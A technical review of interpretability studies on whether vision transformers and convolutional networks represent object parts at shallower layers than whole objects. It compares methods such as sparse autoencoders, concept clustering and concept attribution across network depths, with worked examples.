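Vision transformers represent colours and textures in shallower layers and objects in deeper ones, much as convolutional networks do. It is still unclear whether they represent parts at shallower layers than whole objects. Two surveys cover several transformers layer by layer, but one has no category for parts, and the other puts a dog and a dog's nose in the same category.

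The question is open because attention can draw on the whole image from the first layer, so a transformer's design doesn't force it to represent wheels before cars. But the first layer may not be able to recognise either, because it has only one round of attention followed by one small network. A wheel 32 pixels wide covers at least four patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the network has to combine information from several patches to recognise it, and a car covers many more.

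### Colours first, objects last

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) compares four transformers that have the same design, with 12 layers and 768 neurons per layer, but were trained differently. One learned from category labels, CLIP from images paired with text, DINOv2 from 142 million unlabelled images, and MAE by filling in missing patches. The researchers labelled the neurons with CLIP-Dissect, using 113,305 images and a list of 20,000 common English words.

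They kept a neuron only if its label fitted better than the average for its layer, which left about 310 to 330 neurons per layer. These neurons and those of a ResNet-50 had 1,450 different labels between them. The researchers sorted the labels into nine categories with the help of two chatbots and checked the result by hand. The table omits three categories (abstract words, names and unknown words) that each made up less than 5% of every layer.

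| Category | Words | Examples | Change with depth in the transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 45 | green, turquoise | Largest category in the first layer, almost gone in the last |
| Textures and materials | 74 | woven, dotted | Common in early and middle layers, less so in late ones |
| Objects and machines | 449 | violin, telescope | Rare early, common late |
| Natural elements and organisms | 254 | elephant, mushroom | Rare early, common late |
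| Places and buildings | 270 | library, cabin | Mostly stable, with a peak in DINOv2's middle layers |
| Activities | 154 | golf, cooking | Mostly stable, but about 25% of labelled neurons in CLIP's late layers |

The labels also become more varied. Early layers have fewer than 100 distinct labels and late layers have about twice as many, although the number of labelled neurons barely changes. In the first layer of the supervised transformer, 19 neurons are labelled "green", whereas most labels in late layers occur only once or twice. In DINOv2, label variety instead falls slightly across the early layers and rises sharply in the last one.

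Dorszewski and colleagues also took a second measurement that doesn't depend on the words. For every neuron, they used a model trained on human ratings to estimate the complexity of the five images that activated it most. The average complexity rose with depth in three of the transformers. In DINOv2, it peaked in the middle layers and dipped before rising again at the end.

ResNet-50 showed the same overall progression when the researchers analysed it in the same way, though its middle layers had more texture neurons and fewer neurons for objects and natural elements than the transformers' did. The similarity is some evidence that a network can develop this progression without the constraint of small receptive fields. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several layers of computation.

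These results can't show whether parts appear before wholes, because each word belongs to exactly one category and no category is for parts. Neurons labelled "wheel" and "car" would presumably both count under "objects and machines", so the growth of that category could come from wheels, cars or both. The list of labels is public, so someone could re-sort it with a category for parts, but this would only partly help. CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a neuron responds, so it may label a neuron that responds to wheels "car".

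The cutoff also limits what the study can show. It adapts to each layer, so it keeps a similar number of neurons in each, even if one layer has many more neurons with a clear meaning than another. And it leaves out more than half of the neurons in every transformer layer.

### Features that people labelled at every layer

One neuron in a transformer often responds to several unrelated things, so labels for single neurons can miss much of what a layer represents. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each token as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and each direction on the list is called a feature. For a token x, it computes

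z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The first line scores every feature against the token and keeps only the k highest scores, z. The second line multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the token. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to bring x̂ close to x. For example, an SAE might rebuild a token on a car's tyre from features for dark curves, rubber and the lower half of objects. The researchers accepted SAEs that left up to 15% of a layer's variation unexplained.

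They trained SAEs on a supervised transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, and labelled 200 features per layer by hand. The total was 6,600 features, which works out to 11 layers per model, numbered 0 to 10. For each feature, they looked at the images and individual patches that activated it most strongly. The patches matter most in early layers, where a feature often responds to a single patch and the rest of the image is little help in interpreting it.

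In a blind test, the researchers and 16 outside participants also judged whether SAE features and single neurons had a clear meaning. Both groups found the features clearer at every layer. However, features in the middle layers were generally harder to interpret than those in early or late layers. Some responded to vanishing points, for example, or to the gap between two objects. If object parts are most common in the middle layers of transformers, the labels are probably least reliable there.

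In all three models, features for lines and colours were common in early layers, and features for objects became more common later. One feature at layer 0 responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner lies inside one patch. It therefore makes very little use of the information that attention can bring in from other patches. Training can apparently make a transformer's early layers local, as early convolutional layers are by design.

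At layer 5, about halfway through the supervised transformer, a feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals. It probably draws on more than one patch, because a patch of fur looks much the same on a forehead as on a back. So this network represents at least one object part by its middle layers.

The survey can't show whether foreheads come before heads or whole animals, because its "object" category covers any feature that captures a concrete, identifiable thing, including sky, ground, a dog and a dog's nose. A growing share of object features could therefore mean more noses, more dogs or more sky. Splitting the category into parts and whole objects would test the order much more directly, and the existing 6,600 labels might be enough for this.

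### A wheel that contributes to a freight car

The same researchers traced how features at one layer affect features at the next. For a feature u and a feature d one layer deeper, they estimate the importance of the link as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′),

where m is the network's score for a class and u′ is the median response of u. This estimates how much the score would fall if u dropped to its median, counting only the effect that passes through d. Suppose a wheel feature is 3 units above its median, each unit adds 0.5 to a car feature, and each unit of the car feature adds 2 to the score for "car". The link then accounts for 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 points of the score.

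For a photograph of a freight car, the most important features at layer 9 respond to wheels, containers and graffiti, and all three contribute to a freight-car feature at layer 10. This is a clear example of a part helping a transformer recognise a whole object, but it is weak evidence about whether parts usually appear before whole objects. The method links only neighbouring layers, so any contributor it identifies for a layer 10 feature has to be at layer 9.

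The wheel feature may also have formed much earlier. Each transformer layer adds to its tokens without overwriting them, so a feature from layer 5 can still be present at layer 9. The researchers found that strongly linked features in neighbouring layers often have similar directions, as they would if the network were passing them on. They also averaged each feature over all the tokens, so their analysis doesn't show that these particular wheels belong to the freight car.

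In their other main example, a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for the whole object appear without earlier features for its parts. The most important features respond to green from layers 0 to 5, to round shapes at layer 6 and to round fruit at layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smith apples appears at layer 9. An apple has fewer distinctive parts than a freight car, so whether parts come first may depend on the object.

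The researchers also compared which features mattered most for different photographs of the same class. The overlap grew in the late layers of all three models, while the overlap between different classes stayed low. This fits the idea that differences within a class fade near the output, perhaps along with the differences between parts. However, the researchers had chosen the features for their effect on the class score, and features chosen that way would probably overlap more near the output anyway.

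### Do objects appear in the middle or at the end?

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a somewhat different order in *VisualScratchpad*. They trained SAEs on layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 (counting from 0) of a large, 24-layer version of CLIP. They describe early layers as capturing colours and simple textures, middle layers as capturing objects, and late layers as capturing whole scenes. They say this agrees with observations from 2025 with PatchSAE, an earlier SAE method by some of the same researchers.

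| Study | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Where a part would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorszewski and colleagues | Colours | Textures and materials | Objects and organisms | Probably with objects or organisms |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Colours and lines | Increasingly meaningful features, such as foreheads | Objects | With objects |
| Lim and colleagues | Colours and simple textures | Objects | Scenes | No separate group |

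The accounts seem to disagree about objects, probably in large part because they use different categories and mean different things by "middle". Lim and colleagues used layer 18 for their case studies because its features matched objects well. That is the 19th of 24 layers, equivalent to the ninth or tenth layer of a 12-layer transformer, which would count as late in the other two studies.

The surveys also differ in whether their labels could reveal a shift to scenes. The 6,600 hand-made labels have no category for scenes, so a feature for weddings or football matches would probably count as "semantic". Dorszewski and colleagues do have a category for places and buildings, and its share of CLIP's neurons stays roughly level with depth. This may not conflict with scenes appearing late, because about a quarter of the labelled neurons in CLIP's late layers have labels for activities, and Lim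 and colleagues describe their late features as capturing "scene-level events". A photograph of people playing golf could fit either the activity label or Lim and colleagues' description.

The evidence for scenes is also weaker. Lim and colleagues show examples of features from each depth but don't count them, so it isn't clear whether object features become rarer once scene features appear. In the convolutional networks that Zhou and colleagues studied, object and scene detectors both became more common with depth, and the same could be true in vision transformers.

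### From separate cars to cars in general

Another way to look for whole objects is to ignore names and ask which patches the network groups together. Li and colleagues did this with the probe that predicts whether two patches belong to the same object. For two tokens x and y, the probe computes

p(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where W is a table of learned weights, b is a learned number and σ converts the result to a probability.

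The probe has to multiply the tokens together because adding separate scores can't show whether they match. Suppose a probe gives every token on car A the score a and every token on car B the score b, then adds the two scores for each pair. Pairs within car A get 2a, pairs within car B get 2b, and mixed pairs get a + b. Since a + b is halfway between 2a and 2b, no cutoff can put both kinds of matching pair above the mixed ones. If the probe multiplies the scores instead, and a is 1 and b is −1, matching pairs get 1 and mixed pairs get −1. On DINOv2-Large, the multiplying probe did clearly better than one that only added.

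It also did better than a probe that first assigned each token to a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes. The tokens therefore hold some information about individual objects beyond their class.

| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of the best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
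| Supervised ViT-Large | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-Large | 76.3% | 0.13 |

A baseline that applies a single cutoff to the distance between the two patches' vectors reaches 77.2% accuracy, which is higher than MAE's best result. For the supervised transformer and CLIP, accuracy hardly changes from layer to layer, so the position of their best layer means little. In DINOv2-Large, accuracy starts to rise in the middle of the network and peaks later.

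To see what the probe detected, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as red paint. In the middle layers, it grouped the patches of each vehicle separately. In the late layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

A simpler image with two identical cars and a boat showed the same change. Before layer 12 of 24 in DINOv2-Large, the probe gave pairs of patches from different cars a probability close to 0. By the last layer, the probability was close to 1 for many of these pairs, meaning the network now represented the two cars as the same kind of thing.

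Li and colleagues suggest that the network first uses position to tell similar objects apart and later discards it. Two identical patches start with tokens that differ only in their position code, so without that code attention would treat them identically. A separate probe for the coordinates of each patch became markedly less accurate at layer 21, which fits this explanation.

The result for the cars can be reconciled with the table, where DINOv2-Large does best at layer 18, if most neighbouring objects in ordinary photographs belong to different classes. Grouping by class would then usually give the right answer, and the error would show only in scenes with several similar objects.

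Layer 18 still has some information about individual objects. Li and colleagues shuffled the same-object signal between patches at this layer and retrained a simple classifier to outline objects from the altered tokens. Its average IoU fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects, and less for classes, from 44.1% to 39.2%. When they instead gave every patch the average signal of its true object, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0%.

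These results complicate the idea that networks represent parts before wholes. DINOv2's middle layers group the patches of a whole car at roughly the same relative depth as the forehead feature in the supervised transformer. But a network can separate two vehicles without classifying either as a car. A transformer could represent a whole object as a group of patches in its middle layers and as a member of a class only in its late layers. The concept "wheel" could then appear in an earlier layer than the concept "car", even if the network groups a car's patches as early as a wheel's.

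### Where a feature responds and what causes the response

People usually name an SAE feature after the patches where it responds most strongly, but in a transformer the cause of that response can be anywhere in the image.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied SAE features in a large version of CLIP. They traced each feature's response back through the SAE and the transformer to estimate how much each image patch contributed, and called the result the feature's effective receptive field, as Luo and colleagues did for convolutional networks. One feature responded most strongly on a patch of floor in the background, but the main cause was spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature responded only when the pills appeared with a frowning face, so the researchers named it "despair".

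They checked their method by starting with a blank image and restoring the patches one at a time, beginning with those that seemed to contribute most to a feature's response. The response recovered much faster than when they began with the patches where the feature had responded most strongly. The advantage was small for features that respond at the same patches that cause the response. Mostly blank images are unlike CLIP's training images, so the test may not reflect exactly how a feature behaves in ordinary photographs.

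This matters for telling parts from wholes. One feature could be mistaken for an open-mouth detector, but it also depends on eyes and a nose, and Han and colleagues call it a "roaring face" feature. Someone who looked only at the mouth would label it a part, although it depends on most of a face. The forehead feature at layer 5 could have the same problem, because the people who named it saw where it responded but not what caused the response. If it relies on the eyes and muzzle below the forehead, the network already uses information about the head at that layer.

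Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of each layer for cases where the response and its cause were in different places. They found few before layer 9, and all of those responded only on the extra token, which doesn't belong to any patch. The share peaked at about 14% at layer 22 of 24. Labels based on location are therefore less reliable in the layers where objects and scenes are common. The researchers acknowledge that their judgements are subjective, and the check may miss features like the roaring face, whose cause includes the place where they respond.

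Other experiments tested what the features cause. In the study with the freight car, the researchers removed all the important features at one layer for a given image and measured how much the important features at deeper layers weakened. In the supervised transformer, the average drop was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen features. The links between features are therefore at least partly causal, although this average doesn't measure links from parts to wholes separately.

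They also removed a single misleading feature for each of seven classes, such as graffiti for freight cars. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The network became better at telling real members of a class from images that showed only the misleading cue, and its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. The network had used graffiti as evidence for a freight car in much the same way as the wheels, although graffiti is neither a part of the car nor the whole car.

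Lim and colleagues point out that removing one feature isn't always enough, because the concept can return through a related feature. They studied a language model that receives its images through CLIP and wrongly described an elderly person with a walking frame as sitting. The active features included some for wheelchairs and for sitting. After two rounds of removing such features, the answer changed to "standing". A network might therefore still be using wheels even if removing a single wheel feature had no effect on its answer.

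### Features can change layers during training

The layer where a feature appears can also depend on how long the network has trained. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small supervised transformer with 12 layers on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training images). They trained SAEs on each layer at many points during this training, using only the extra token that the network uses to classify the image.

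The researchers followed each feature by comparing how strongly it responded to each of 50,000 test images at different layers and points in training. Two sets of responses counted as similar if they ranked the images in a similar order. From these similarities, the researchers computed the feature's average layer at each point in training. For example, a feature found equally at layers 7 and 8 early in training, and equally at layers 5 and 6 later, would move from an average of 7.5 to 5.5. They called a shift of more than one layer "migration".

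Most migration was towards the input and happened early in training. In the parts of the network and stages of training with the most movement, features moved an average of about 2.5 layers towards the input. Migration towards the output was rare, peaking at 4% of features. Deep layers settled first, and shallow layers never became as stable.

A shift of 2.5 layers is large compared with the differences researchers look for between parts and wholes. In VGG-16, the peaks for parts and objects were two layers apart. Comparing a briefly trained network with a fully trained one could therefore show a different order even if both had the same features. This is less of a concern for widely used models, since little migration remained at the end of training.

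The experiment can't show whether parts and wholes migrate differently. Järve and colleagues had no labels for either, and their similarity measure may not distinguish them because, as with CLIP-Dissect, a wheel feature and a car feature could rank the images almost identically. A feature that appears to move from layer 8 to layer 5 could then be a car feature at layer 8 and a wheel feature at layer 5. The researchers did identify features that responded mainly to one ImageNet class. The share of these features rose from 8% after the first epoch to 33% at the end of training, but it had no clear connection with migration.

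Training a finished network on a new task can change its layers again. Dorszewski and colleagues retrained three of their transformers to recognise either 200 species of birds or eight kinds of blood cells. In both cases, the late layers then had fewer distinct labels and a larger share of colour neurons. The researchers expected the bird task to need more attention to details and parts, since many species differ only in features such as the beak or the wing, but the share of neurons for natural elements and organisms rose only slightly on average. There was no category for parts, so a change from "bird" to "beak" wouldn't have shown up in these shares.

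## How does the chosen layer change what a concept explanation shows?

The same explanation method often gives broader-looking concepts when applied to a deeper layer of the same network. In the clearest example, the last group of layers in ResNet-50 merges much of a police van into one concept, while the group before it separates the body, the emergency lights and the tyres. Some of this difference probably comes from the deeper layer's coarser grid. Much of the evidence is a few example pictures.

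### Concepts as groups of activation vectors

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, treat the responses of all of a layer's units at one position as a vector. In ResNet-50, the last group gives 49 vectors per image, and the group before it gives 196. SSCCD collects these vectors from many photographs of one class and groups them without any labels for parts or objects:

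1. Write each vector as a weighted sum of a small number of the others: φ_j ≈ Σ c_ij φ_i, where c_jj = 0 so that no vector can stand for itself. A vector from a tyre should mostly need vectors from other tyres.
2. Remove outliers, then group the remaining vectors, using |c_ij| + |c_ji| as the similarity between vectors i and j. Vectors that help to build each other end up together.
3. Find the main directions along which the vectors in each group vary. These directions span a subspace, and that subspace is the concept.

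Earlier methods usually treated a concept as a single direction. A subspace can contain several directions, which helps when a concept varies in appearance. For example, SSCCD grouped basketball players' shirts of many colours into one concept.

To show where a concept is present, SSCCD measures the angle between each position's vector and the concept's subspace. A smaller angle means a better match. Suppose a layer has three units, and the tyre subspace covers the first two. The vector (3, 4, 0) lies entirely in the subspace, so its angle is 0°. The vector (3, 4, 5) has a length of about 7.1, and its projection onto the subspace has a length of 5, so its angle is 45°. The method enlarges the grid of angles to the size of the photograph, and the researchers name each concept by looking at the resulting maps.

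### A police van at two depths

Vielhaben and colleagues used five concepts per layer. For the police van class in ImageNet, they describe the following results.

| Layer | Grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, last convolutional layer | 14 × 14 | Livery; windows; tyres and underbody; street; buildings |
| ResNet-50, second-to-last group | 14 × 14 | Livery and windows; emergency lights; tyres and underbody; street; sky and background |
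| ResNet-50, last group | 7 × 7 | Broader concepts, such as one for the upper van, including part of the body, the windows and buildings behind it |

The two ResNet-50 rows give different explanations of the same answer. In the second-to-last group, the emergency lights are the second most important concept, contributing 3.1 to the class score on average, compared with 5.4 for livery and windows and 1.2 for tyres. The broad concept from the last group shows that the upper van matters, but not that the lights do.

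The comparison between the two groups covers a single class and doesn't measure how broad a concept is. The settings also differ slightly, since Vielhaben and colleagues used 128 photographs for most layers but 512 for the last group because its maps have fewer positions. Each layer therefore has 25,088 vectors before random thinning (128 × 196 or 512 × 49), but the last group's vectors come from a wider variety of vans.

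SSCCD assigns every vector that isn't an outlier to exactly one of five groups, so the average group holds a fifth of them at either layer. A deeper layer can therefore move the boundaries between groups, but it can't make all five "broader". If one group grows to take in more of the van, another has to shrink. The concept maps can still all look larger, because a vector may lie close to several subspaces and because of how the method enlarges the maps.

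### What a coarser grid does to a concept map

Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that enlarging the maps may partly explain their result, since maps from the last group must be enlarged twice as much. In a 224-pixel image, each position on a 14 by 14 grid stands for a square 16 pixels wide, while each position on a 7 by 7 grid stands for a square 32 pixels wide, with four times the area.

Enlarging a map fills in the values between neighbouring positions, so if only one position matches a concept, the match fades out gradually around it. The match reaches zero 16 pixels from the centre of that position on the finer grid and 32 pixels on the coarser one. The coloured patch is therefore up to 32 pixels wide in the finer map and up to 64 in the coarser one, even if both layers represent exactly the same thing.

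In an invented example, a van is 160 pixels wide and 96 high, and its light bar is 32 pixels wide and 16 high. If the light bar lines up with the grid, it fills two positions on the finer grid. On the coarser grid, it fills half of one position, and the other half shows roof or sky. A map from the last group will therefore colour some roof or sky along with the lights, however specific the network's response is.

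This could explain why the broad concept spills over onto the buildings behind the van and why the lights don't appear separately. It explains less convincingly why one concept spans the whole upper part of the van, because even on the coarser grid this van is five positions wide and three high, which leaves room for separate concepts in different rows.

A simple control would be to average each 2 by 2 block of vectors in the second-to-last group before clustering them, giving both layers a 7 by 7 grid. If the lights and tyres still formed separate concepts in the earlier layer, grid size couldn't be the cause of the difference. SSCCD doesn't include this test.

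### Parts in the last layer

VGG-16's deepest convolutional layer has separate concepts for livery, windows and tyres, so the deepest convolutional layer doesn't always merge an object's parts. This layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so grid size explains the three rows of the table at least as well as depth does. Distance from the output could also explain them, because VGG-16 has several more layers between its last convolutional layer and the class scores, whereas ResNet-50 only averages its last maps and computes a weighted sum.

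*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, a follow-up by Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), gives stronger evidence that deeper layers don't always show whole objects. It reports concepts only for the last layer before the class scores, and many of them are still parts. For the police van, a ResNet-50 with an improved training procedure gave roughly windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. For the beach wagon (an estate car), the original ResNet-50 gave car body, windows, roof, wheels and street.

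The beach wagon result is the closest match to the earlier comparison, since it comes from the last group of layers in a standard ResNet-50 and uses five concepts. Yet MCD separates the car into four parts, despite the 7 by 7 grid. The class is different, and MCD bases its maps on the size of each concept's share of a vector instead of an angle, so we can't tell from these two results which change made the concepts narrower.

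MCD uses the last layer because that is where the contributions of concepts add up exactly. The method splits each vector into one piece per concept plus a remainder. Only averaging and a weighted sum follow, so the class score splits in the same way:

class score = Σ (φ_l · w) + b,

where φ_l is the average of concept l's pieces over all positions, w is the list of weights for the class and b is a constant. The sum includes the remainder. If windows contribute 6, lights 3, tyres 1 and the remainder −1, the score is 9 plus the constant. At an earlier layer, the steps that follow aren't linear, so this exact split isn't available. Choosing the last layer of ResNet-50 thus gives a complete account of the score but the coarsest maps.

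MCD also shows that judging breadth by eye is unreliable. It first describes the original ResNet-50's concepts for the beach wagon as narrower than those of the version with improved training, then concludes that the original network's are broader.

### One named concept at several layers

SSCCD and MCD find concepts that the user hasn't named, so changing the layer can change which concepts they find. Methods based on concept activation vectors start from a concept the user has named. Changing the layer in these methods can't split "car" into "wheel" and "door", but it can change where "car" appears on the map and how important it seems.

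TCAV, the original test with these vectors, counts how often a shift along the concept's direction raises the class score, but not by how much. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, where "grass" and "dimples" could get the same TCAV score even if one contributes far more to the prediction.

Visual-TCAV measures the size of a concept's contribution and also produces a concept map. To find the vector for "wheel" at one layer, it takes the average activations on pictures of wheels, subtracts the average on random pictures, and averages the result over positions. The vector has one weight per unit, which is higher for units that respond more to wheels than to random pictures. The concept map is the weighted sum of the units' activation maps, with negative values set to zero.

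The method then calculates how much each activation contributes to the class score by raising the layer's activations gradually from zero to their actual values and adding up the effect of each one. It rescales the positive contributions, multiplies them by the units' weights and by the strength of the concept map at each position, and sums the results to get the concept's attribution.

A concept can have different attributions at two layers even if the evidence comes from the same place in the photograph. In this invented example, the position over a wheel provides 0.4 of the evidence for "car" at both layers, and the concept map is 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

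| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a unit with weight 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Evidence from a less specific unit | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Weight of the less specific unit | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Attribution of "wheel" | 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |

The attribution more than doubles, although the wheel's position contributes the same amount to the prediction. The earlier layer carries more of that evidence in units that also respond to other things, such as dark curves in general. A low score at an early layer therefore doesn't show that the network ignores wheels. The layer may not yet have units that respond mainly to wheels, or the example pictures may differ from the random ones in some other way at that layer, such as mostly showing a road.

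De Santis and colleagues compared the last seven layers they selected in each of three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In their example photograph, the earlier layers don't recognise "car" well. But earlier layers give finer maps, as a church photograph shows for "pews". The researchers attribute this to smaller receptive fields, but a finer grid would have the same effect on the maps.

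Attributions usually rise with depth. This finding is better supported than the maps because it includes averages over 200 photographs per class. For "golf ball", however, the concepts "dimples" and "spherical" can contribute more at earlier layers than at the last one, depending on the network. A user who looked only at the last layer could therefore underestimate how much these features helped the network recognise the ball.

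The researchers also changed the starting point from zero to an average activation or random noise. The ranking of photographs by attribution stayed nearly the same at every layer, with an average correlation of at least 0.96. That check used five concepts, most of them patterns such as stripes and honeycomb, so it provides little evidence about parts and whole objects. The researchers used only the last layer in their other main tests of accuracy, which involved adding coloured tags to photographs or removing a concept from the activations.

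Attributions for a part and its whole can't be subtracted from each other, because both concepts can use the same units at the same position. If "car" scores 0.5 and "wheel" scores 0.3, the rest of the car doesn't account for 0.2. De Santis and colleagues give "car" and "wheel" as an example of such related concepts. Their method can compare the importance of a part and a whole at one layer, but because of this overlap it can't measure how much of the whole's importance comes from the part.

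### Following concepts back to the pixels

Besides enlarging a coarse map, two other methods show a concept by connecting a layer to individual pixels. They give different impressions of what happens with depth.

Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, trace each pixel forwards through VGG-16. They rotate the network's filters by 180 degrees and use them to spread the pixel's value from layer to layer, along only the paths that were active for that image. Pixels whose values flow most strongly into the same unit form a region, which the researchers call a part.

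In one study, a picture of a car typically shows at least five regions at layer 2, including the car body and the background, but only three at the last pooling layer. The study concludes that shallow units tend to represent a specific part, while deep units combine several parts into an object.

This is weak evidence for that conclusion. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the network halves their width five times, so the last pooling layer has a single position for the whole picture. The starting number of five regions is partly the researchers' choice. Some of the regions are background, and the regions may overlap. They come from example images, not from a count across many cars. The drop from five to three could mean that the network merges car parts, or that fewer units dominate the deeper layers.

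*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) traces concepts in the opposite direction, from a layer back to the image. Ordinary networks don't allow this to be done exactly, so *FaCT* uses B-cos layers. A B-cos layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies it by a number that is larger when the input points in the same direction as the weights. That number is fixed for any one image, so the layer amounts to multiplying the inputs by known weights.

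For example, suppose two pixels have values 4 and 3 and weights 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted sum is 4.8, and the cosine similarity between the pixel and weight vectors is 0.96. If the layer multiplies these two numbers, its output is about 4.6, and each pixel contributes about 2.3. A chain of such layers also reduces to one weighted sum of the pixels, so every concept's response equals the sum of the individual pixels' contributions.

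FaCT replaces the activations at selected layers with features from a sparse autoencoder, and the rest of the network uses only those features. The class score is therefore a sum of contributions from the concepts at any selected layer, not just the last. Each layer's concepts account for the whole score, but the kind of concept can differ between layers. For a school bus, a late layer has a concept for a part, "wheel", while an early layer has one for a colour, "yellow", which contributes 4.3% of the score.

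Parchami-Araghi and colleagues define a concept's size as the number of pixels needed to cover 80% of its positive contributions, averaged over images. They find that concept sizes vary widely across layers in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For example, a late layer of a convolutional network has a small "bike helmet" concept, and an early layer of a transformer has a large "wooden texture" concept. The transformer also has concepts for small parts, such as sharp ears, and for large scene elements, such as tiles.

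The layer where a concept appears therefore doesn't determine its size, though average size may still increase with depth. This suggests that the broad patches in enlarged maps can be misleading about how much of an image a late concept depends on.

Size also doesn't reliably distinguish parts from wholes. A bike helmet is a small whole object, and a wooden texture can cover the entire picture without being an object. To find out whether the deeper layer merges the parts of a van, researchers would need to compare each concept's pixels with outlines of the lights, tyres and whole van.

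FaCT's settings also vary between layers. In ResNet-50, the autoencoder keeps 16 active features per position in the last group and 32 in each of the two groups before it. The earliest of the three has 8,192 features in total, half as many as each of the others. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose these settings partly for accuracy, so the layer isn't the only thing that changes in their comparison. Results from B-cos networks also may not apply to ordinary ones, although adding the autoencoders lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

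### Numbers for each layer

Of these comparisons, only Visual-TCAV and FaCT measure differences between layers over many images. Visual-TCAV measures how much a named concept contributes, and FaCT measures the size of its concepts and how many classes share them. In FaCT's convolutional network, a larger share of the concepts in earlier layers respond across many classes. An explanation of a police van from an earlier layer is thus more likely to include concepts that other classes share. These measurements don't show whether an object appears as one concept or several.

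The claims that parts merge into wholes are based on SSCCD's police van example and the pathway study's example images. Such examples can show that merging sometimes happens, but not how often. Many of SSCCD's pictures also come from the photographs that match a concept most closely. This makes the concepts easier to name but may make them look more consistent than they are.

An early layer may seem to have fewer meaningful concepts simply because of how researchers display them. Concepts such as upward-facing curves are hard to recognise from whole photographs. In FaCT's user study, 38 volunteers rated how easy it was to find a meaning in a set of ten images, with or without the pixel contributions. Showing the contributions raised the average rating by about half a point for early-layer concepts that had scored at most 2.5 out of 5 without them. Some increase would occur by chance, because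 these concepts were selected for their low ratings.

De Santis and colleagues came close to a fair test of how precisely each layer locates a concept. They trained a network on photographs with coloured tags in known positions, then compared the concept maps with the true positions at three layers, with grids of 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7. They shrank the true outlines to each layer's grid instead of enlarging the maps, so differences in enlargement couldn't affect the score. With their standard settings, the overlap was 0.43 for one tag and 0.45 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. But they averaged the results over the three layers because they wanted to compare ways of scaling the maps, so the results don't show whether the deepest layer was less precise.

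## What besides the layer decides whether an object is split into parts?

Even at a single layer, an explanation can show a car as one concept or as several. This can depend on which pieces of the image the analyst compares, how many concepts they look for, or which words they use.

### The pieces of the image

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which finds concepts for a class without labelled examples. They applied it to Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet:

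1. Take 50 photographs of a class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, using a fast method that groups neighbouring pixels.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full input image, fill the rest with grey, and record the activations at a deep layer called mixed_8.
3. Group the segments into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs.
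4. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster to estimate how much it matters for the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues chose the three segment sizes to capture textures, parts and objects. A whole object can be a single segment only if it is fairly small. A wheel that covers 2% of the photograph can fit in one segment, but a car that covers 30% would be split across several.

| Segments per photograph | Average share of the photograph | Segments needed for the car | Segments needed for the wheel |
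|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.7% | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 2% | 15 | 1 |
| 80 | 1.25% | 24 | 1.6 |

Real segments vary in size, so these numbers are rough. But a car this large will usually be split into several segments at every setting, whatever the layer represents. "Car" could then become one concept only if the clustering grouped those segments together. A distant car that covers 6% of the photograph could be a single segment.

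Once enlarged, a wheel segment takes up about as much of the layer's grid as a whole-car segment, so a coarse grid blurs small parts less than it did for the police van. Enlarging also makes size matter less when ACE groups segments, and ACE put two car windows into one concept although one was twice as big as the other. But the network processes each segment without its surroundings, so it may respond to a wheel differently than it would in the full photograph.

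In one test, 30 people had to find the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. In another test, they had to tell four segments of one concept from four random segments of the same class, and chose correctly 95.6% of the time. For ACE's concepts, however, the tests covered only the segments nearest to each cluster's centre. Fifty photographs give up to 7,250 segments, and ACE keeps at most 1,000 of them.

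The participants also described each concept in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". So people can disagree about whether the same segments show a whole or a part.

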